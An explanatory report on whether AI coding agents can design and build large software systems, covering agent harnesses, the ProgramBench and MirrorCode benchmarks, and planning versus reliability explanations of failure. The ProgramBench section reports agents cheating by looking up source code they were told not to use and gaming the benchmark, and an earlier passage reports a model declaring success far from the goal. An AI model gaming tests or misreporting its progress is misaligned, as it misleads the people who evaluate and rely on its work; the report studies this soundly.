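# Whether AI coding agents can build large software systems from abstract specifications

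## What building a system from an abstract specification involves

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and seeing the results. Most well-known tests of such agents set small tasks, such as writing one function or fixing one bug in a mature project that other people designed long ago. Users now also give agents a description of what a piece of software should do and leave them to design and build all of it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) lists the questions a human programmer faces before writing any code for such a project: which language and build system to use, how to organise the code, which data structures should represent the program's main entities, and how to detect and report errors. An agent that starts from a description has to settle the same questions. The paper argues that the answers shape a codebase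 far more than any single later change does.

### How a coding agent works

A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The harness, the program around the model, does that for it and supplies its tools and instructions. Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are two widely used harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex runs. The harness builds a prompt from its own instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with an ordinary message to the user, which the harness treats as the end of the turn.

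Nothing in this basic loop checks that the work is complete. If the model reports success too early, the agent stops unless the user or an extra part of the harness makes it continue. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, but the tool does not guarantee that the plan is good or that the agent follows it.

Everything the model takes into account at one time has to fit in its context window, which holds both the prompt and the response. The window has a fixed size in tokens, the short units into which text is split before the model processes it. Since every command and its output stay in the prompt, a session with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex deals with this by compaction. Once the conversation passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the user had to trigger compaction, and the model wrote a summary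 to replace the conversation. Bolin reports that Codex now compacts automatically, and that the new list includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Compaction doesn't change the files on disk, so an agent can always reread its own code, but it is more likely to lose the reasons for its design choices, because often no file records them.

### The parts of a software system

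A repository is the folder that holds a project's files, usually with the history of their changes. It contains the source code, configuration, documentation and tests, and it lists the project's dependencies, which are libraries written by other people that the code relies on. The build is the series of steps that turns all this into something a computer can run. A test suite is a set of small checks that each run part of the software on a known input and compare the result with the expected one.

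An interface is the set of names, inputs and outputs through which one piece of software uses another. Some interfaces are external, such as the commands a user can type, and others connect the parts of the system to each other. The architecture is the division of a system into parts, the interfaces between those parts and the data they share. Users see little of the architecture directly, but its quality affects how many files a developer must change to add a feature later.

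### Two senses of "abstract"

A specification can be abstract because it fixes the program's behaviour completely but leaves its structure open. The builder may divide the code in any way, but each input has one correct result, and anyone can settle a dispute by running the program. A specification can also be abstract because it leaves part of the behaviour open, so two builders may deliver programs that behave differently and both satisfy it.

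These two kinds of openness make different demands on the builder, and they affect who is responsible for a failure. A wrong result is the builder's mistake when the behaviour is fixed, but when it is left open, a disappointing result may come from the builder's poor decision or from something the requester didn't think to mention. Most requests mix the two, as three examples of increasing openness show.

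### Three specifications

One task in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that starts agents in an empty directory, is to write a Python library that reads TOML, a simple format for configuration files with lines such as `b = 1.0`. Python normally stores 0.1 as the nearest binary fraction, which is slightly off, so a user who needs exact values may want to supply a different converter. The library must therefore provide a function, `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`, whose `parse_float` argument is that converter. If the file contains `precision-matters = 0.982492` and the user supplies Python's exact decimal type, the result must be exactly 0.982492. Whole numbers must bypass the converter. If the converter returns a list or a dictionary, the function must fail with a `ValueError`, but not the library's own error for invalid TOML. That last rule is easy to get wrong because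 the library's own error is a kind of `ValueError`, so a careless check would accept either. The task does not specify how the parser should work internally.

The next example leaves much more to find out. *PEP 617* (van Rossum, Galindo Salgado and Nikolaou, 2020), one of the design documents in which Python's developers propose large changes, called for a new parser for CPython, the standard implementation of the language. The parser turns a program's text into a tree that the rest of the system can process. The old parser could look only one token (a word or symbol) ahead, which was too little to enforce some of Python's own rules. Special-case code had to enforce one such rule after parsing, and some reasonable-looking programs could not be allowed at all (Python Software Foundation, 2020). The proposed parser tries the alternatives of a rule in order and backs up when one fails.

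PEP 617 specifies the type of parser, the grammar notation, the three parts of the new machinery, and a migration over two Python releases during which users could switch back to the old parser. It does not list the places in CPython that have to change. The implementation, by Galindo Salgado with van Rossum and Nikolaou as co-authors (*PEP 617 implementation*), touched 91 files and added 27,057 lines. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the proposal to test agents, calls the difficulty of working out exactly what has to change, from the proposal and the existing code, perception complexity. It calls the difficulty of making those changes correctly, without breaking the rest of the system, implementation complexity.

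The most open of the three is a single line. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked towards the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The goal doesn't specify which web pages the browser must display, how fast, or with whose libraries. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, attributes several disappointments to such gaps. Agents told to implement the web's standards worked in depth on features that few pages use. They paid too little attention to speed until the instructions demanded it. The first simple version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the initial specification.

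Besides the one line, the project had the official standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript in its repository, Lin told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The standards specify much of a browser's behaviour in detail, but not how much of a browser to build. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that a few days later a programmer working with one agent produced a browser in three days, in 20,000 lines of code against about 1.6 million in Cursor's project. Both fit the description "web browser", despite the eighty-fold difference in size. The smaller program renders HTML and CSS. Cursor's attempted much more, although its JavaScript engine did not yet work.

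The decisions left to the builder differ accordingly:

| Decision | TOML parser | PEP 617 | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Fixed: Python | Fixed by the existing system: C and Python | Open; the Cursor project used Rust |
| Modules | Open | New pieces outlined; changes to existing modules open | Open |
| Data structures | Results fixed, internals open | Must produce CPython's existing syntax tree; internals open | Open |
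| Error handling | Fixed, down to the type of error | Old parser as the guide; mechanism open | Web standards for faulty pages; recovery from crashes and memory leaks open |
| Order of work | Open | Release steps fixed; order of coding open | Open, including which features matter most |

### Tests and existing programs as specifications

Unlike a written requirement, a test needs no interpretation, because it pairs an input with the result the software must give. An agent that can run a test suite while it works therefore has a second specification that it can use to find its mistakes. It can run the tests, see which ones fail, change the code and repeat. An existing program can serve the same purpose and covers more cases, because it gives an answer for any input the agent tries. Programmers call such a source of correct answers an oracle.

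The developers of the Python parser proposed in PEP 617 had an excellent reference for testing it, the parser they were replacing. They regularly compiled Python's whole standard library, 1,641 files and about 750,000 lines, and compared the two parsers' syntax trees in every detail. PEP 617 reports that this even exposed a few bugs in the old parser. The comparison provided little evidence about how the new parser handled faulty programs that both should reject, an area the developers acknowledged they had not explored extensively. Nor could they use the old parser to check how the new one handled programs that only the new one would accept.

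In ProgramBench, the agent receives a working program without its source code, together with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original program serves as an oracle that completely determines the correct behaviour, but the agent learns the details only by running it, so it has to decide what to try. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command.

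A score therefore means little unless we know what the agent could see. An agent that can see the tests can keep repairing its code until they pass, but it can also write code that satisfies only those tests and fails elsewhere. When the tests are hidden, the agent has to derive the behaviour from the specification and invent its own checks. In the TOML task, a separate container runs the hidden tests after the agent submits its repository, and the agent never receives the results. This separation takes some care to maintain. While checking their tasks, Yang, Shi and colleagues found that one set of programming tools already included the original software the agent was supposed to rebuild, so the agent could have used it as an oracle.

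Hidden tests can depend on details that are missing from the specification. The version of PEP 617 that Peng and colleagues gave to agents omits the sections on testing and validation, which might have disclosed the hidden tests. It also adds names that the original proposal lacks, including the folder for the new parser generator and several functions inside it. Without those names, a sound implementation could fail because its folder or functions didn't match the names used in the tests. The additions make the task fairer and a little less abstract. Any finite test suite also leaves some behaviour unchecked, so even a perfect score does not prove that a program is correct.

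Many of these benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, in which a task counts as solved only if every test passes. A submission that passes 387 of 388 tests scores zero. Scoring by the share of tests passed, however, can make a program look better than it is. Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share does not reliably track how much of the software works. The share is still useful for identifying near misses, which are failed submissions that pass at least 90 per cent of their tests.

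All-or-nothing scoring also means that one small error can fail an entire system. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 388 tests, and the tests are independent, it passes all of them only about 2 per cent of the time (0.99^388 ≈ 0.02). At 99.9 per cent per test, this rises to about 68 per cent. Real tests are not independent, because one bug often breaks many of them, but a low score still does not necessarily mean that the design is bad.

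A coding agent that fails to build a large system may not have planned top-down, or it may have lost information along the way and made small errors. Top-down planning means deriving the architecture and the order of work from the overall goal, before and during the work. An agent that skips it may write sound pieces that do not fit together. The two kinds of failure can look alike from outside. When Lin first tried to build the browser with a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, he asked it for a detailed plan and then repeatedly urged it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and often declared success when it was far from the goal. Lin concluded that the task was too large and needed to be divided into smaller ones. A reader could equally conclude that the agent had a plan and lost track of it.

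## Two explanations of failure and what each predicts

According to the planning explanation, agents fail because they do not derive their work from an overall design. This explanation is based on arguments about human programmers that are decades older than language models. According to the reliability explanation, agents fail because small errors and lost information add up. This explanation is based on arithmetic and experiments with very simple tasks.

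### Why the division into parts matters

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two designs for the same small program. The program read lines of text, made further versions of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and printed all the versions in alphabetical order. The conventional design had one module for each stage (reading, shifting, sorting and printing). All of these modules worked directly on the stored text, so a programmer who changed the storage format had to change every one of them. In Parnas's alternative, one module stored the text and the others could reach it only through a few functions, so the same change affected only that module.

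Parnas recommended listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and designing each module to hide one of them from the rest, rather than dividing the program by the order in which it processes its data. Both designs work and can produce exactly the same output, so a test suite that checks only behaviour would give them the same score on delivery. The difference would appear only when someone had to change the program.

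An agent that takes the requirements one at a time may write the same storage format into five parts of the system and still pass every test. The agent can't tell from any single requirement that the five parts will share a format, so it has to look at the whole specification to see that the format needs its own module.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program solves its problem, rather than the program text. Naur called this understanding a theory. People who have the theory can explain why each part is the way it is and can see how the program should meet a new demand. In one of Naur's examples, a second group of programmers set out to extend a compiler, with its full text, its documentation and advice from the original group. Several of their proposals ignored facilities that the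 documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers spotted the problem immediately and found simple solutions within the existing design. Naur concluded that programs decay when people modify them without grasping the theory, and that nobody can recover the theory from documentation alone.

A coding agent is in much the same position as Naur's second group whenever it starts a new session or continues after compaction. The comparison may exaggerate the agent's handicap, because Naur generalised from a few cases of human programmers, who need weeks to read a large program. An agent can reread a program of moderate size in minutes if it fits in the context window.

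### The claim that language models cannot plan

Neither argument establishes whether a language model can produce a good design. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) argues that models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and that many claims to the contrary confuse approximate knowledge about plans with the ability to generate a plan that can run. A model may know roughly how people build compilers, for example, and still propose a step that depends on something that does not yet exist. The paper recommends having the model propose candidate plans and a separate, provably sound program check them.

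Coding agents already work somewhat like this. The model proposes code, and a compiler or a test suite rejects much of the incorrect code. But no comparable tool rejects an architecture because it will be hard to extend, so the objection still mostly applies to the kind of decision that interested Parnas.

Since early 2024, developers have also begun using rewards for correct results to train "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported that even these models eventually failed when a puzzle grew longer, and suggested that the models' thinking was an illusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that these were failures of execution. The models evidently knew the right plan, they argued, since they had followed it correctly for many steps before going wrong.

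The general claim that models cannot plan is hard to reconcile with agents that now complete software tasks lasting a working day or more. The narrower claim that agents plan well enough for a day's work but poorly for the architecture of a large system is still open.

### The arithmetic of small errors

The reliability explanation needs no weakness in planning at all. The earlier calculation for 388 tests works for any number: an agent that meets each of *n* requirements independently with probability *p* meets all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For 400 requirements, this gives:

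| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number missed | Chance of meeting all 400 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.9999 | 0.04 | 96% |

An agent can move down this table by repairing its errors, even if its first attempt is no better. Suppose it gets 1 per cent of requirements wrong at first, but finds and repairs nine in ten of these errors without breaking anything else. The remaining error rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so its chance of delivering a complete system rises from 1.8 to 67 per cent. If it repairs 99 in 100, the chance is 96 per cent.

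However, an agent can only repair the errors it finds. If it has to rely on its own tests and misread a requirement when writing the code, it may well misread it the same way when writing the tests.

If errors are independent, most failed attempts should also come close to meeting the specification. An agent that gets 5 per cent of requirements wrong would miss about 20 out of 400 in a typical attempt, and would have about one chance in a billion of meeting them all. Its all-or-nothing score would stay near zero as its error rate fell from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, then rise steeply as the rate fell below 1 per cent.

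Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to get *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*, the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to *s*. For a 50 per cent chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99 per cent per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9 per cent and about 6,900 at 99.99 per cent. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks barely better on short tasks but can handle tasks ten times as long.

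### Where independence fails

Requirements often depend on shared decisions. Suppose an agent meets all 400 of a system's requirements unless it picks an unsuitable data format, which happens in one attempt in ten and breaks 100 requirements. It meets 97.5 per cent of the requirements on average and delivers a complete system in nine attempts out of ten. An agent with the same average but independent errors would deliver a complete system about once in 25,000 attempts. It would typically miss about ten scattered requirements, whereas the first agent breaks a quarter of the system when it fails.

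The remedies also differ. An agent can fix ten scattered faults one by one, but if it handles 100 effects of a bad format that way, it may add 100 special cases and keep the format. Starting over helps only if the agent then chooses a different format, so a model that chooses the same one on every attempt will keep failing.

Running a model several times on the same task shows whether such common causes exist. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done this, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed its data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. According to the account of their analysis in Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, one model's runs on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. So success depends heavily on the combination of model and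 task, and less on chance than the simple formula implies. The common cause could be a bad plan, a missing piece of knowledge or one very hard step.

### Does the error rate stay the same through a task?

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If its 50 per cent horizon is *h*, it completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of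 the time.

Under this model, the horizon for 80 per cent success should be about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 data, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than a fifth of those that took around 12 hours, where a constant rate would predict less than 1 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, but noted that combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

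Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The curve gives the probability of success as exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the timescale and a *k* below 1 means that the failure rate falls. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute, perhaps because it has understood the problem.

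The curve does not prove even that much. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an attempt has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hour on an easy task and a 30 per cent chance on a hard one. Overall, 60 per cent of attempts survive the first hour, 75 per cent of those survive the second, and 84 per cent of those survive the third. The failure rate appears to fall only because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early. Zhao proved that many such curves are consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, so more measurements of the same kind cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Ord had mentioned this problem in 2025.

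Researchers have to check individual steps to find out what happens during a task. Zhao gave models chains of small sums, each using the result of the one before, and compared accuracy on the same 24 sums when they were the whole task and when they were the first half of a 48-sum task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 sums was 31.5 percentage points lower in a 96-sum task than in a 48-sum task. Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt, although the list was only 144 tokens longer. A success rate measured on a small task may therefore overestimate how often a model gets the same step right in a large one. The models were small and the sums artificial, but the finding suggests a weakness that better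 planning would not fix.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues had earlier designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs.

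The main experiments used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would have had about an even chance of completing 69. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, so a small fixed error rate compounding over many turns could not explain the whole result.

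Next, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen proportion of wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when all the earlier answers were correct, which they attribute to the length of the context. It fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely kept their accuracy in the longer context but still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

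Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models that weren't using thinking. Compaction could help a coding agent in the same way by removing old errors from its context.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single response. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not add more than six numbers with 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176, which would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. These results are from September 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

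The experiment shows that a model can fail on a long task even when given a perfect plan, so failure on a long task is not in itself evidence of bad planning. It does not show why coding agents fail. Planning in the experiment means choosing the steps and their order, and does not include deciding how to divide a system. Sinha and colleagues also point out that in real tasks the plan can affect how many actions are needed and how difficult each one is.

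### What longer time horizons show

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first analysis, when METR put the doubling time at seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

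These figures are evidence against the strongest form of both explanations. Agents that could not plan at all, or whose error rate training could not reduce, would have failed well before tasks of that length. The figures do not distinguish between the weaker forms, because a longer task usually needs both a better plan and more correct steps.

A 50 per cent horizon is also a poor guide to reliable work. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent success on tasks of about 24 minutes. If the failure rate instead falls as it did in the earlier data, with *k* at 0.6, those tasks would be only about a minute and a half long. Ord concluded in February that horizons for 99 per cent success are deeply uncertain. METR does not report them, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks,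 most of them very short.

Other analyses give reasons to trust the trend more than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours.

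Everyday work may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so it is a weak measure of how far off METR's figures are. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour task.

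Design judgement is also harder to score than a program's output. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, which solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing priorities and designing an evaluation are more like top-down planning than like adding numbers. These results give some support to the planning explanation,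 though none of the tasks involved designing a large software system.

### What each explanation predicts

If only one of the explanations were true, coding agents should behave as follows:

| What researchers can observe | If planning is the main problem | If reliability is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of failures | Broad collapse, with many related tests failing together | Near misses, with a few unrelated tests failing |
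| Effect of a supplied plan | Large gain, because the hardest decisions no longer fall to the agent | Small gain, because errors in carrying out the plan remain |
| Effect of more context or budget | Small gain if the agent goes on patching the same design | Clear gain, because the agent loses less information and can find and repair more errors |
| Effect of newer models | Gains on small tasks carry over to large systems only if design improves too | Slight gains per step produce a steep rise in completed systems |
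| Effect of later changes to the requirements | Each change affects more of the code and breaks more of what worked | Errors increase roughly with the size of the change |

Several of these signs can mislead. One mistyped name can stop a program from starting, so every test fails even though the design is sound. Parnas's conventional design, however, could pass every test. The pattern of failures shows whether the errors share a cause, but a researcher has to read the code to tell whether that cause was a design decision. Counts of near misses in tests that start from an empty directory have the same limitation.

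Besides replacing the agent's own planning, a supplied plan can give the agent the names that the hidden tests expect, save it from reading many files, and leave more of the context window free. An improvement could come from any of these effects. If there is no improvement, the plan may have been poor, or the agent may not have followed it. Experiments with supplied plans therefore need to record whether the agents followed them.

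Some results fit both explanations equally well. Success should fall as systems grow, because there are more parts to fit together and more steps to get right. Newer models should do better, whether they design better or make fewer slips. Even a test that changes the requirements later is imperfect, because the program grows as the agent adds to it, and a larger program is harder to search and leaves less room in the context window. To isolate the effect of the design, a researcher would have to ask the same agent to make the same change in two programs of similar size, one designed by an agent and one by experienced programmers.

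Both explanations can also be true of the same failure, because the design determines how many chances the agent has to go wrong. Suppose an agent has to add 20 features and makes each edit correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. If the architecture confines each feature to five places, the agent has to make 100 edits and has a 90 per cent chance of getting them all right. If each feature requires edits in 30 places, the agent has to make 600 and the chance falls to 55 per cent. A better architecture would prevent most of those failures, and so would an agent that made a tenth as many errors.

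## Tests that ask an agent to rebuild an existing program

Researchers can specify a program's behaviour completely and leave its structure open by giving an agent a working program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and asking it to write another that behaves the same way. Two benchmarks released in 2026 use this design. No model fully solved any ProgramBench task when the benchmark was released in May, but the best model solved more than half of MirrorCode's tasks when it came out in June. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, had also scored highest on ProgramBench, so most of the gap must come from differences between the two tests.

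### Turning a repository into a task

To build ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues collected open-source projects written mostly in C, C++, Go and Rust. A compiler turns code in these languages into an executable, a file that a computer can run but people cannot easily read. For each project, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out how to build the executable, wrote tests of its behaviour, and removed everything from the repository except the user documentation. The executable and documentation then went into a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files.

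At first, the team built each program in place and had an agent delete the source code, but the clean-up often missed caches and build files, which the agents taking the test found. The final version avoids this by using a fresh container with no project history or internet connection. File permissions let agents run the executable but not read it, so they can't use decompilers, which reconstruct source code from executables.

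The internet ban also followed a failed experiment. The team gave four models access to the internet, told them not to look up the source code, and had a panel of nine model judges inspect the logs. A majority of the judges found cheating on 36 per cent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1 per cent for GPT 5 mini. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. On one task, five objected to an agent reading the code of libraries that the original program probably used, while four thought this was fair. According to Snorkel AI (2026), which runs its own coding benchmark, the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming ProgramBench even without internet access.

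The finished benchmark has 200 tasks. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest about 2.7 million. The programs range from small command-line tools, such as the file finder fzf, to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

Yang and colleagues did not test the tasks on people, but they guess that the average task would take a person or team days, weeks or months. John Yang, the first author, told Snorkel AI (2026) in an interview that he could not write FFmpeg from scratch in a month.

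### Making and checking the hidden tests

Each test runs the program on some input and checks results visible from outside the program: the text it prints, the files it writes, or its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code. It measured which lines its tests ran and kept adding tests to reach the others. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that confirmed only that the program had ended normally, and the agent revised them. The team then discarded every test that the original program did not pass consistently and any that a dummy program could pass, leaving 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

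In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran 79.7 per cent of the source lines on average, against 56.8 per cent for the projects' own tests. Twelve projects provided a harder comparison because they had substantial tests of the whole program's behaviour. On those, the generated tests covered slightly less than the projects' own, at 62 per cent against 66. A test can run a line without detecting every error in it, so these figures are an upper limit on how thorough the tests are.

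Whether the tests are fair is harder to settle, because a test writer who can read the source code can target an obscure case that no outsider would think to try. Yang and colleagues answer that every task is solvable in principle, because the agent can run any command that a test will run and see the correct result. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. But the agent still has to work out which inputs are worth trying. If a program behaved strangely only when a file contained one particular word, an agent could observe that behaviour but would almost certainly never come across it. Yang and colleagues count this kind of exploration as part of the challenge. Exploration is an engineering skill, but an agent that lacks it can fail the tests even if its design is good.

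Some of the tests were also unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that on 34 of the 200 tasks, the original program itself scored below 90 per cent on the hidden tests, so even a perfect copy would probably have failed. Anthropic attributes the low scores to flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program. It left these tasks out of its own evaluation and, in the remaining 166, ignored every test that the original did not pass.

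### ProgramBench scores from May to July 2026

The first evaluation covered nine models in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, with a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps per task. No model passed every test on any task. ProgramBench also counts a task as almost solved if a submission passes at least 95 per cent of its tests, which allows 38 failures on the median task. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level on 3 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6 per cent. The other six never did. All the models tended to do better on the same small tools and worse on the same large systems.

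A score of zero is not surprising with so many tests. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent with independent errors would need to get 99.91 per cent of behaviours right to have an even chance of passing all 770 tests on the median task. But only 207 of the 1,800 runs in May, or 11.5 per cent, passed even three-quarters of their tests. Independent errors would have to be very frequent to cause so many failed tests, so at first sight the results look more like the broad collapse that the planning explanation predicts.

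Judging by the logs, at least some of it may simply be due to agents stopping when their programs were still far from complete. GPT 5.4 typically issued just 17 commands per task, wrote nearly all of its code in a single step and cost an average of 33 cents. Across the nine models, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1 per cent of runs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the time and step limits did not hold the models back, but it also means that the agents usually stopped with time to spare. A program that lacks half of the original's features will fail many tests, even if the rest is well organised.

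The number of solved tasks stayed at zero for about a week. Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced in May that GPT-5.5 had solved the first one. It did so at two levels of reasoning effort, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

Anthropic's July results are much higher, but they use a different measure, the average share of hidden tests passed on the 166 tasks it kept. Each attempt had five episodes. In each new episode, the agent continued from its existing code and could use up to a million more tokens. Claude Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the tests after the first episode and 93 per cent after the fifth. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 80 to 90 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5 from 84 to 93. An average of 93 per cent could mean that the agent completed many of the programs or very few.

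Between episodes, Opus 5 cut the share of failed tests from 17 to 7 per cent by returning to its own code. If a bad architecture had caused most of the early failures, further work on the same codebase should have helped much less, unless the agent also reorganised it. Many of the failures were apparently gaps or errors that the agent could find and fix with more work. Anthropic also tried a team of five agents, using a pre-release version of the same model. The team reached an average of 60 per cent of tests passing 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, but used more tokens.

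A ProgramBench score listed under Claude Fable 5 may belong partly or wholly to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards refuse some requests or pass them to Opus 4.8, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the rate of these fallbacks on ProgramBench as 100 per cent.

### MirrorCode: visible tests and far larger budgets

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed *MirrorCode* with METR. The benchmark's 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The agent again gets documentation and an executable that it can run but not read, and it has no internet connection. Each task also specifies the programming language, and most of the programs have versions for six languages.

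The biggest difference from ProgramBench is that the agent can see some of the tests. It can use them to learn which behaviours matter and to score its code at any time without ending the session. Epoch AI holds back 34 per cent of the tests on average, so that an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected outputs in a table. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, and scoring is all-or-nothing. Scoring takes place in a separate container without the original program, so the new one cannot secretly call it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

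| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the task |
| Budget per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps (May 2026) | Paper: 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit. Leaderboard: 10 billion tokens and 7 days |
| Fully solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% (May 2026) | 56% (June 2026) |

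Epoch AI's best-known example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go, nearly twice the size of ProgramBench's median program. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best model-built versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates. Few users would notice this failure, but the task still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

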